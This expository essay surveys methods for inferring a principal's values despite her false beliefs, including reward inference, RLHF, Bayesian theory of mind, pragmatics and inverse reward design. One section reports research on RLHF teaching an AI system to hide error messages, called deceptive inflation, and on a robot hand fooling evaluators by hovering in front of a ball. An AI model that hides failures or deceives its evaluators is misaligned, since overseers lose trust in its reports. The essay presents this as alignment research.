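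Language models can show a similar weakness. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as characters who could not hear or understand part of a scene, such as a sentence in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. Zhang paired each scene with a version containing a different hidden fact to correct for lucky guesses. After this correction, 11 openly available models used the hidden fact in 67% of replies when their character could not understand it and in 72% when their character could not hear it, even though most of the models answered correctly when asked separately what the character had perceived.

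Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake, though some models that avoided it in one format made it in another. Changing only how the prompt laid out the scene raised the rate for Gemma-4-31B, an open model, from 0 to 62 percentage points. The models stopped making the mistake when they were given only what the character could observe. The assistant can't limit himself this way because he has already seen the map. The study is also only indirect evidence about inferring what someone wants, because Zhang's models were speaking for a character.

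### Options the principal never considered

A machine can misread what a person values if it assumes she knew about options she never noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet next to it concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

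The mistake enters through a part of the noisy-choice model that the sign ∝ conceals. Written out in full, the model is:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / (the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options)

The sum should cover only the options the person was choosing between. If the observer includes an option she didn't know about, he treats it as one she considered and rejected.

This assumption can be harmless. Suppose that closing the south gate does no damage, closing the west gate does 1 unit and closing the east gate does 2. A protective mayor values each option at minus the damage, and a hostile one at plus the damage. Let β be 1, and let the assistant start with even odds that the mayor is protective or hostile. The mayor knows only about the south and west gates, and chooses the south. An assistant who knows this should be 73% sure that she is protective. If he wrongly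 assumes that she also considered the east gate, he will be 88% sure. He has credited her with rejecting an option she never thought about, but a protective mayor would have rejected it, so the error moves him closer to the truth.

Now suppose that the mayor knows only about the east gate and an old north gate, which would do 3 units of damage. She chooses the east gate because it would do less damage, and an assistant who knew her options would again be 73% sure that she is protective. But this assistant has never heard of the north gate and assumes that she was choosing between east, west and south. The east gate is the most damaging of those three, so he wrongly becomes 88% sure that she is hostile, even though his calculation is correct for the options he has listed.

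Freedman and colleagues found both patterns in simulations where a robot watched a person cross a grid containing lava. The errors cancelled out when the person's list of available routes and the robot's list both included the best route, and one list contained the other. A robot whose list was too short scored 0.04 points lower on average than a robot with the right list, and one whose list was too long scored 0.04 higher. They proved that the expected loss is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and each mix-up between lists is as likely as its reverse. An observer with the curse of knowledge won't meet the second condition, because it will usually add options rather than leave them out.

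The worst results came when the person didn't know the best route and the robot didn't know some of the routes she was considering. The average loss was 2.06 points, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included all of hers. In one example, she took the better of two terrible routes. The robot compared it with shorter routes through less lava and inferred that she liked long journeys and lava. Such cases were unusual, and the median loss was zero for every kind of error.

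Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, so that the list is less likely to omit one the person had in mind. This helps the mayor's assistant only a little. If he adds the north gate to his list, he will still be 73% sure that she is hostile, because he thinks she passed over two better gates. To correct the mistake, he has to remove the options she didn't know about, which means working out what she believed as well as what she wanted.

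### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Developers train many language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A human evaluator compares two pieces of a model's work, a program infers a reward function from many such choices, and further training steers the model towards higher reward. The evaluator is the principal, and the program is the observer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the evaluator sees only part of the work but the program treats her choices as if she had seen all of it.

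In one example, an AI system installs software and can run a command that hides error messages, and an evaluator reads the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 to her, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. If the log is empty and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the system hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, she values the log at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6. She therefore prefers it to an honest error message, which she values at −5. Her choice is reasonable given what she can see, but the program inferring her values treats it as a preference for what really happened and rewards the system for hiding its failures.

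Lang and colleagues proved that this kind of training can go wrong in two ways. They assumed that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. Suppose training produces a policy that is best by the inferred reward but not by her real values, while another policy is best by her real values but not by the inferred reward. Compared with the other policy, the trained one must show at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes her overestimate the results by more. In *overjustification*, it sacrifices some quality to give her a better view of good work. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

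The obvious remedy is to tell the program what the evaluator saw. For the simplest cases, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes showing the reward model only the evaluator's view during training. Lang and colleagues modelled the evaluator's beliefs in four small simulated settings where the standard method had failed. They found the best policy in three, though in one of those they were lucky. The program also needs to know how the evaluator interprets what she sees, which differs from person to person. Her beliefs about what the system can do may matter too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar and Deshmukh, 2025) found that such beliefs significantly changed human participants' stated preferences.

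Even a perfect model of the principal's beliefs may not be enough to infer her values. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system had arranged to hide any errors. Her choices can reveal only the average value she places on these two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, and not how much she prefers one to the other. A reward function that strongly favours hiding errors can therefore fit her feedback perfectly.

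An evaluator can also have all the relevant information and still overlook what matters. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hard to notice. Evaluators can split nearly evenly on either kind, and the standard method treats a near-even split as a sign that the options are about equally good.

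This can put the options in the wrong order even when most evaluators prefer the better option in every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to see. Evaluators prefer A to B 52.5% of the time and A to C 52.5% of the time, but they prefer B to C 62% of the time because C's faults are obvious next to B. If each pair comes up equally often, B wins more comparisons overall than A, and the standard method ranks B first. Xing shows that collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't correct this. Votes are more informative when evaluators notice more of the difference between options. In Xing's model, an evaluator who is half as sensitive to a difference needs about four times as many comparisons to reveal which option she would prefer if she saw the difference clearly.

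## Can beliefs and values be inferred together?

The assistant misjudged the mayor when he fixed her beliefs in advance and inferred only her values. He could instead treat both as unknown and infer them together from what she does. Decision theorists have shown that this can fail even when the person is perfectly rational and the observer can record every bet she makes. Researchers who have made progress on the problem considered bets along with what the person could see, where she went to look, or what happened after someone acted.

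### Why bets do not reveal beliefs

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage hoped to measure how likely someone thinks an event is by observing which bets she accepts. But her choices also depend on how much money is worth to her in each outcome. Suppose Ann and Bea are both indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £20 if it stays dry. Bea values a pound equally in either weather, so she must think rain is twice as likely as dry weather, which puts the chance of rain at 2/3. Ann thinks the chance is only 1/2, but she will need taxis if it rains, so each pound is worth twice as much to her in wet weather.

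| | Chance of rain | Value of £1 if wet / dry | £10 if it rains | £20 if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | 2 / 1 | 1/2 × 10 × 2 = 10 | 1/2 × 20 × 1 = 10 |
| Bea | 2/3 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 2/3 × 10 × 1.5 = 10 | 1/3 × 20 × 1.5 = 10 |

The two women will agree about every bet on the weather, because only the product of probability and value affects their choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains how to construct such a double for anyone. Let p(s) be the probability a person gives to a state of the world s, such as rain, and let u(x) be the value she puts on a payoff x. An observer can pick almost any other probabilities q(s) and write:

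p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [ (p(s) / q(s)) × u(x) ]

The term in square brackets is the payoff's new value, which depends on the state. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*. The only restriction is that q can't give zero probability to a state the person thinks possible. Every bet has the same expected value under both descriptions, so we can't tell from the person's bets which one is true.

Savage's theory gets a single answer by assuming that a payoff has the same value in every state. Under that assumption, the person who bet on rain must be like Bea. His axioms rule out some state-dependence, such as preferring £10 to £20 when it rains and £20 to £10 when it doesn't. But doubling the value of all money in wet weather leaves every ranking of prizes unchanged, so Ann satisfies the axioms too. The economist Edi Karni therefore objects that constant utility is a convention, and that nothing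 in a person's choices supports it. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler worked out a version of Savage's theory in which utility can depend on the event, and the probabilities are then no longer unique.

Baccelli illustrates how arbitrary the convention can be with an example based on work by Schervish and colleagues. Suppose a dollar will be worth one pound if it rains and two pounds if it stays dry, and someone is indifferent between getting £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. Two observers can calculate correctly from this and still disagree about her beliefs. One who assumes that pounds have a constant value concludes that she thinks the chance of rain is 1/2. In dollars, the same bets are $10 if it rains and $5 if it stays dry, so one who assumes that dollars have a constant value concludes that she thinks it is 1/3.

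One remedy is to collect other evidence. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries that specify both the state and the prize. For instance, a coin toss could lead either to rain and £20 or to dry weather and £10. Ann would prefer this to a toss between rain with £10 and dry weather with £20, while Bea would not care which she got. The coin fixes the chance of rain, so their answers depend on how much they value money in each state, not on their opinions about the weather. But because a coin toss cannot actually decide the weather, Ann has to imagine the lottery and report what she would choose, and Savage's followers had wanted to do without such reports.

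Some decision theorists think that choices can separate probability from utility only when people can influence the event. If Ann could make rain slightly more likely, she would have more reason to do it the more money she was carrying, but the amount would make no difference to Bea. Baccelli argues that this kind of influence isn't always necessary, because the problem is less severe for some people who don't maximise expected utility, though he doesn't claim that this makes the original project succeed.

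### Following someone who goes to look

People often gather information before they choose, and an observer who knows what they saw has some independent evidence about their beliefs. Baker and colleagues used this in a 2011 experiment. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, visit a campus with only two parking spots. A hungry student leaves his office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean one.

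Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. He would have stopped at the first truck if he had liked Korean food best, and stayed at the second if he had preferred Lebanese to Korean. He must also have thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, or he would have had no reason to look.

In the model, each step costs the student a little, and a meal is worth a different amount at each truck. The observer considers many combinations of desires and initial beliefs, and works out how a nearly rational student with each combination would walk. For a single step, Baker and colleagues write the calculation in 2017 as:

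P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

The percepts are what the student sees, which the model calculates from his line of sight. Unlike with bets on the weather, the observer knows when the student's beliefs must have changed and can compare what the student did before and after.

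As with the two Harolds who walked to the library, a stronger desire can still make up for a weaker belief, because the detour only sets a minimum for the product of the two. To distinguish between such explanations, the model assigns roughly equal prior probability to all the combinations on its list.

Baker and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of 16 people who watched animations of such walks. In the 2011 analysis, the correlation was 0.90 for what the student wanted and 0.76 for what he had believed at the start. They suggest that beliefs are harder to infer because movements are often directed at a goal. Reaching for a glass shows that someone wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

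The 2017 paper reports almost the same figures for its first experiment, but this probably isn't an independent replication, because both papers describe 78 scenarios and 17 participants, six women and eleven men, one of whom the researchers excluded for misunderstanding the instructions. The later paper adds a second experiment with 176 people, who learned which food the walker preferred and had to work out from his path where three unseen food carts stood. The table shows how the full model and three simpler ones correlated with people's answers.

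| Model | What he wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model in the second row wrongly assumes that a principal knows what the observer knows. This makes the inferred beliefs useless, and it also makes the inferred desires worse, because a model that can't represent the student's hope of finding a Mexican truck can't explain his detour well.

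The movement model did nearly as well as the full one on beliefs, so the belief column is weak evidence that people reason about minds. However, the movement model needed ten weights fitted to people's answers, and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters, while people's answers varied more gradually. The third column is stronger evidence for the full model, because the movement model did much worse there even with 48 fitted weights.

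These correlations show that people infer beliefs and desires roughly as the model does, but not that the inferences are correct, because the walker was a shape on a screen with no actual beliefs or desires. Baker and colleagues also left five scenarios out of their main 2017 analysis because no rational student would have taken those paths. They point out that people may plan efficiently when they walk to get food, yet fall well short of the model in other decisions. Observers who expect the same efficiency everywhere would then misjudge others. Ying and colleagues have since used this kind of joint inference to explain how people interpret statements about what someone else believes.

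The mayor's assistant may be able to use this sort of evidence. If the mayor sends someone to check the water level on Mill Lane before she decides, she probably cares about what is there. If she gives the order before the messenger returns, her reason for it probably doesn't depend on what he reports.

### Temptation, wrong controls and failing memory

The walker in these experiments may be ignorant, but he plans well. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* (2016), also allowed for people whose preferences change as a temptation gets closer. Their model uses *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward worth u after a delay of d steps counts for:

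u / (1 + k × d)

The number k measures impatience. Suppose, with invented figures, that k is 1, a doughnut is worth 5 to a woman, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps beyond it. When she sets out, the doughnut counts for 5/4 = 1.25 and the café for 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for 5 and the café for 10/3 ≈ 3.33, so she goes in.

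An observer who assumes that the woman plans consistently will conclude that she likes doughnuts better. Evans and colleagues' program also allows for the possibility that she gave in to temptation. It distinguishes a *naive* person, who doesn't foresee giving in, from a *sophisticated* one, who does. Suppose another route reaches the café in six steps without passing the shop. At the start, the café by that route is worth 10/7 ≈ 1.43 to her, while the doughnut is worth 1.25. If she is sophisticated, she knows that the short route will end in a doughnut, so she takes the longer one.

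The program also considers false beliefs, because she may have taken the long route without knowing about the short one. Seeing her on several days, with different shops open, would help to distinguish the two explanations. When Evans and colleagues showed people the same choices, the participants also explained some of them by systematic departures from the best plan. As with the food trucks, this is evidence about how people interpret others. The program can find only the kinds of error that its designers included.

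People can also be wrong about what their own actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where do you think you're going?* (2018), studied people who misunderstand how a system responds to their controls. Someone who has confused left with right will steer away from her goal, but her steering would be sensible if the controls worked as she thinks. Reddy and colleagues first observed people on tasks with known goals. They looked for the rules of movement that would make each person's actions nearly optimal, and took these to be the person's beliefs about the system. On a new task, a machine can use those beliefs to infer what the person is trying to do, then choose the action that will actually do it.

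Reddy and colleagues tested this in simulations and with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the game Hong and colleagues also used. They report that it identified people's intentions more accurately than methods that treat mistakes as random. The approach depends on the tasks with known goals because without them, an odd goal could explain bad steering as well as a wrong belief could. A flood drill might serve this purpose in the mayor's town. If her only task in the drill is to keep the market dry, her orders show which gate she thinks protects it. The assistant must then assume she believes the same thing on the night of the storm.

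People may also act without information they once had but have since forgotten. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models this with a simulated person in a T-shaped maze. She has to look at an object in a side room, remember it, and walk to whichever end of the maze contains the same object. At every step, each memory of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. She knows how bad her memory is and plans as well as she can with it.

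With θ = 0, she looks once and walks straight to the correct end. At 0.4 she looks for longer, and at 0.7 she sometimes turns back to check again. At 1 she doesn't look at all, because she would immediately forget what she saw, and picks an end at random. An observer who didn't know about her memory might think she is indifferent to the object when θ = 1, although she wants the same thing in all four cases.

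Zhu and colleagues' program keeps a list of possible values of θ and, for each one, a sample of what the person might currently remember. After each action, the program gives more weight to the values of θ that best predicted that action. After 100 steps, its estimate of θ was off by less than 0.01 on average. A simulated assistant that used these estimates mostly did nothing for people with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told very forgetful people where to go.

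This is an easy test, because the simulated people followed exactly the memory model built into the program. Real forgetting is more complicated, so the model would not exactly match the mayor's memory. The program was also given the goal from the start, so it inferred beliefs with the values fixed, which is the opposite of most inverse reinforcement learning.

### How a false belief turns into a false goal

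The observer may be able to show the principal two short records of what a machine did and where it ended up, then ask which she prefers, instead of only watching what she does. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) found that asking her to choose between these records, called *partial trajectories*, can separate her goals from her false beliefs about what will happen next.

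In their example, a robot searches for treasure on a grid, and its owner wants it to get there quickly. Record A shows one step to the left edge. Record B shows two steps towards the treasure on the right. If the owner thinks the left edge is a dead end, she will prefer B. If she thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, she will prefer A, even though her goal is the same.

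To choose between A and B, she must give each a score. Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways to do this, where r is the reward for taking an action in a given position:

partial return = sum of r over the steps shown

cumulative advantage = sum over the steps shown of (value of the action taken − value of the best action available)

bootstrapped return = sum of r over the steps shown + V(final position)

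The value of an action includes everything the owner expects to follow from it. V is her estimate of the reward that will follow from the final position, and it may be inaccurate. To see how the scores differ, suppose the grid is a row of seven squares, with the robot on the second and the treasure on the seventh. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, as in the original example, and the treasure adds 10 (an invented figure).

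| Score | What the owner believes | A | B | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Makes no difference | −1 | −2 | A |
| Cumulative advantage | The row wraps around | 0 | −3 | A |
| Cumulative advantage | The left edge is a dead end | −2 | 0 | B |
| Bootstrapped return | The row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | A |
| Bootstrapped return | The left edge is a dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | B |

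Partial return can't be a good description of how she chooses, because it always favours A, the shorter record, even if she thinks the robot is heading for a dead end. The other two scores depend sensibly on her beliefs, but they differ in what a machine learns when those beliefs are wrong.

Suppose that the row does not wrap around, but she thinks it does. A machine that interprets her choices as cumulative advantages will learn that moving left is the best action, even from the leftmost square. If it knows that there is a wall there and assumes that she knows too, it can explain this only by inferring that she values pushing against the wall, so it assigns a large reward to doing so. The robot will then go to the left edge and keep pushing instead of going to the treasure. The same mistake could lead the assistant to conclude that the mayor wants water on Mill Lane.

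A machine that uses the bootstrapped return learns two separate functions, r and V. Her mistake appears in V, which gives the left edge a high value, while r still rewards only the treasure and penalizes each step. The machine can then ignore V, plan with r and its own correct map, and send the robot to the right.

The machine can separate r from V because V depends only on where a record ends. Suppose the robot reaches the left edge in one step in one record, and wanders to the same square in three steps in another. Whatever the owner thinks lies beyond the edge counts equally in both records and cancels out, so her preference for the shorter record can come only from r. Once the machine knows r, it can learn about V from her preferences between records that end on different squares.

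Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under two axioms. The first is that a reward function r can express the principal's preferences between whole futures. She prefers the future with the higher long-run average reward, and if the averages are equal, the one that does better along the way. This axiom excludes someone who discounts the future so heavily that she would take one large benefit today over a small benefit every day forever. It also excludes someone who cares about anything missing from the machine's description of a situation, such as whether the machine kept a promise made an hour earlier.

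The second axiom requires that she prefer one short record to another exactly when she prefers the whole future she imagines following it. She imagines these futures using a policy and a rule for how the world responds. The rule can be false, but in these futures the long-run proportion of time the world spends in each state must not depend on where the record ended. She must therefore expect the effects of any short record to wear off eventually.

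If both axioms hold, then by the theorem some pair of r and V accounts for all her choices between records, and in every such pair, r expresses her true preferences between whole futures. This is true even if she has false beliefs about what comes next.

The second axiom is a serious limit for the flood gate, because a mayor who thinks a flooded hospital will change the town permanently doesn't expect the effects to wear off. The axiom also excludes some harmless cases, such as a person who actually judges records by partial return, with V equal to 0 everywhere. Marklund and Van Roy show that a machine can often handle these cases by adding an imaginary state, where nothing good or bad happens, to its model of the world.

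The method was tested on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one of them thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two people made different choices, yet the method recovered the same reward function from each. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned more slowly when V varied more from square to square, and faster when both records ended on the same square.

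No real people took part, and the result depends on how people make such comparisons. Knox and colleagues had proposed cumulative advantage because they thought it described human choices better than partial return. If they are right and the person's beliefs are false, all three learning methods can go wrong, including the one based on bootstrapped return. For instance, someone shown a record of a game might choose the player who made better decisions over the one who reached the better position. Her false beliefs about which decisions are good would then enter r.

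### When the evaluator misreads what happened

The robot's owner in Marklund and Van Roy's paper can be wrong about the future, but she sees correctly what the robot has already done. People who evaluate AI systems are often wrong about what a system has done. In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and they approved because they thought it had grasped the ball.

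Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. If the machine knows that she thought she saw a grasp, it can learn that she likes grasping and stop hovering. Lang's earlier work with other colleagues had described her belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic and assume that she thinks in *features*, such as whether the hand has the ball. Her feedback on a video is then:

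feedback = sum over features of (how strongly she believes the feature is present × how much she likes it)

The actual outcome's value follows the same formula, but uses each feature's true strength instead of the strength she believed it had. The machine is given what she believed about each video and must infer how much she likes each feature.

Suppose a person rates videos on two features, "grasped" and "hand in front of the ball". She gives a 5 when she believes both are present and a 0 when she believes neither is. From these ratings, the machine can infer only that the two features are worth 5 together, so it might conclude that she likes hands in front of balls. Suppose it then shows her a grasp filmed from the other side. She believes the ball is grasped but the hand is not in front, and she gives another 5. Grasping must therefore be worth 5 to her, and having the hand in front of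 the ball must be worth 0.

The machine can now rate a hand that hovers in front of the ball without touching it, even though the evaluator has never believed she was watching one. It subtracts her rating for "grasped" from her rating for both features and gets 0. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears whenever the machine can build every combination of features that can occur by adding, subtracting and scaling combinations the evaluator has believed she was seeing. They call such a belief model *complete*. Some evaluators' beliefs don't meet this condition, and more ratings of the same videos won't remove the ambiguity.

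In practice, nobody knows which features an evaluator thinks in or what she believes about each video. Lang and Forré prove that a different model can replace the true one if it is complete and flexible enough to represent every set of values and feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model, because weighted sums of those features may be able to represent a person's concepts. They report no experiments on this proposal, and checking that the condition holds for a real evaluator could be as hard as finding out what she believes.

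### What each method takes for granted

All of these methods can separate beliefs from values only because the observer already knows or assumes something else.

| Method | What the observer infers | What the observer must be told or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's bets | Probabilities and utilities | A payoff is worth the same in every state |
| Food trucks (Baker and colleagues) | Desires and initial beliefs | The layout, what the walker can see, the cost of a step, which beliefs and desires are possible, and that he plans nearly rationally |
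| Evans and colleagues | Preferences, false beliefs and inconsistency over time | Which kinds of error are possible and how each affects planning |
| Reddy and colleagues | The person's picture of how her actions work, then her goal | The goals of some earlier tasks, and that her picture hasn't changed since |
| Zhu and colleagues | How fast she forgets and what she now believes | Her goal, how the environment works and how forgetting works |
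| Marklund and Van Roy | Rewards and expectations | How she compares records, that she sees correctly what each one shows, and that its effects are temporary |
| Lang and Forré | How much she likes each feature | What she believes about each observation, or a model flexible enough to replace that knowledge |

Two of these methods would require the assistant to know what the mayor was trying to achieve on at least some occasions. He may know this from drills or quiet days, but not from the storm itself. Marklund and Van Roy's method would require far more comparisons than any mayor has time to make. The assistant can most easily find out what she has been able to see, and the food-truck experiments suggest that knowing this would improve his judgement of both what she wants and what she believes.

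## What does a stated instruction add?

The student who walked past the food trucks was looking for lunch and had no reason to care whether anyone could tell what he wanted. The mayor chose her words so that her assistant would understand and act on them, which gives him more evidence of what she wants. But her order is still an action taken with limited knowledge, few words and little time. If the assistant treats it as her goal rather than as evidence of her goal, he may carry it out exactly and defeat her purpose.

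### Three ways a wish can go wrong

People have long used stories about wishes to warn against careless wording. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and forgot to exclude his food and his family. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200. Their son dies in an accident at work, and his employer pays them £200 in compensation.

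*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair and can't reach his mother, who is inside a burning building. The machine doesn't understand English, so he sets it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

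Stories like the Outcome Pump can involve three different failures that are easy to confuse. In this one, the owner's formula covered where his mother should be but left out something else he valued, which was that she be alive.

A request can also be based on a false belief held by the principal, which is a *belief-reality mismatch*. If the mayor thinks the water will run into empty fields, she has no reason to add anything to her order. A longer order would help only if it included her purpose. If she had said "close the east gate to keep the hospital dry", the assistant could have seen from his map that closing the gate wouldn't keep the hospital dry.

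In other cases the hearer ignores a plain purpose. If the mayor tells her assistant to get everyone out of the hospital and he leaves the patients on the pavement in the storm, he can't blame her wording. In Jacobs's story, the man who enchanted the paw wanted to show that people who interfere with fate regret it, so probably no wording would have been safe.

A sympathetic hearer can fill in what a speaker left out, but if the speaker is mistaken, someone has to discover the mistake. Neither filling the gap nor finding the mistake helps if the hearer doesn't care about the speaker's purpose, and Soares warned that a machine could understand people's intentions without acting on them. In a 2024 note on his essay, Yudkowsky objected to people citing it as a claim that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand or predict human values. He had meant that these values contain a lot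 of information, which matters for what a machine would have to *want*.

The essay concludes that a wish is safe only with a genie that shares all the wisher's standards of judgement, and that the wisher then doesn't need to say anything. The argument is persuasive for a device that might satisfy a formula in any physically possible way. But a listener with the right values and only ordinary knowledge still needs instructions. Firefighters would want to rescue the mother, but someone has to tell them that she is inside and which floor she is on.

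### How hearers recover more than the words

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people can communicate more than their words literally mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* defines an implicature as meaning or implying one thing by saying something else. Under Grice's *cooperative principle*, hearers assume a speaker is trying to contribute what the conversation needs. They expect her to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give enough information but not too much. If the mayor asks during the storm whether anyone is at the east gate, her assistant will assume she wants something done there.

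Hearers also rely on *common ground*, which is what both people know, and know that the other knows, and so on. Suppose the mayor and her assistant both know that the hospital is empty. If they heard this together at a briefing, she can order the east gate closed without explanation. If they heard it separately, she might expect him to object, and would normally explain the order. If she doesn't, he can't tell whether she has forgotten that the hospital is there or assumes he knows it is empty.

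The *rational speech act* model turns this reasoning into probabilities. As Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain, the listener imagines a speaker who is choosing words for someone who takes them literally:

literal listener: P(meaning | words) is equal for every meaning that fits the words, and 0 for the rest

speaker: P(words | meaning) ∝ exp(α × (ln P(meaning | words) for the literal listener − cost of the words))

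listener: P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) for the speaker × P(meaning)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and α measures how reliably the speaker chooses the best words, as β does in the noisy-choice model. In their example, a speaker wants to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, using only one of the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". She says "blue". The table assumes that α is 1, every word takes the same effort to say, and each object is equally likely before she speaks.

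| What she means | Chance that a literal listener picks it after "blue" | Her other option, and the same chance | Probability that she says "blue" | What the listener should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | "square", 1/2 | 1/2 | 60% |
| Blue circle | 1/2 | "circle", 1 | 1/3 | 40% |
| Green square | 0 | "green", 1, or "square", 1/2 | 0 | 0% |

"Blue" fits the square and the circle equally well, but a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". The listener therefore leans towards the square.

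This inference goes wrong if she doesn't know the word "circle". "Blue" would then be her only word for the circle, so she would always say it when she meant the circle, but only half the time when she meant the square. The listener should therefore assign a probability of 2/3 to the circle. The mayor's assistant could make the same mistake if the mayor has never heard the name "outer east gate" and he reasons that she would have used it if she had meant that gate.

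Lack of time can have a similar effect. If saying "circle" carries a penalty 0.69 larger than saying any of the other words, the speaker is equally likely to say "blue" for either blue object, and the listener learns nothing about the shape from hearing it. So the assistant should infer less from what the mayor leaves out of a shouted order than from what she omits in a written one.

Listeners seem to consider what a speaker knows. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, told 50 people about Laura, who has received three letters of a kind that nearly always contain cheques. She says how many she has looked at and that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet much less on three cheques than on two, since she could have said "all". When she had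 looked at only one or two, this difference disappeared.

That analysis left out people who didn't accept the premise, for example because they thought Laura knew about all three letters after looking at two. This excluded about 40% of the answers when she had looked at only one or two letters. A second experiment, with number words, found a subtler effect. When Laura had looked at two letters and said that one had a cheque, people bet less on three cheques than on one, but not clearly less on two. They seem to have worked out that the unopened letter might contain a cheque and that the other letter she had looked at did not.

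In these experiments, Laura told people what she had seen. The mayor's assistant has to guess both what the mayor has seen and which words she considered. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, a 2023 study, found that people's inferences depend on which unspoken alternatives they expect, but left open how to build these varying expectations into the rational speech act model.

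The model also assumes that the speaker is speaking for herself. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which uses the model to study language models, adds rules about what a speaker may say, with different rules for asserting a sentence and for reading it out. The same distinction matters for orders. If the mayor reads out an order that the council drafted, her assistant learns less about what she believes than if she had worded it herself.

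### What the designer had in mind

A programmer who writes a reward function for a robot is also giving an instruction, though a very precise one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argued that the robot should treat even this as evidence of what the programmer wants. They assume that a designer is likely to choose a reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the situations she has in mind:

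P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in those situations)

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the stated reward to the true one.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives an example in which Alice designs a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects Rob to meet only grass and dirt, so she never considers lava. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her reward function subtracts 1 for each step and gives lava no value of its own. Rob later must choose between a three-step route with one step across lava and a safe route of seven steps. The short route scores −3 and the long one −7, so Rob drives into the lava if it takes the reward function literally.

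With inverse reward design, Rob would consider what Alice might have wanted. She tested her reward where there was no lava, so every possible value for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. Her stated reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and Rob's opinion of lava should not change. The table shows three values that Rob might consider equally likely.

| True value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
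|---|---|---|
| −100 | −103 | −7 |
| 0 | −3 | −7 |
| +100 | 97 | −7 |

The average value of the short route is still −3, so a robot that maximises the average will drive into the lava. To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the behaviour with the best worst case. The worst case is −103 for the short route and −7 for the long one, so Rob takes the long one. They acknowledge that a robot this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

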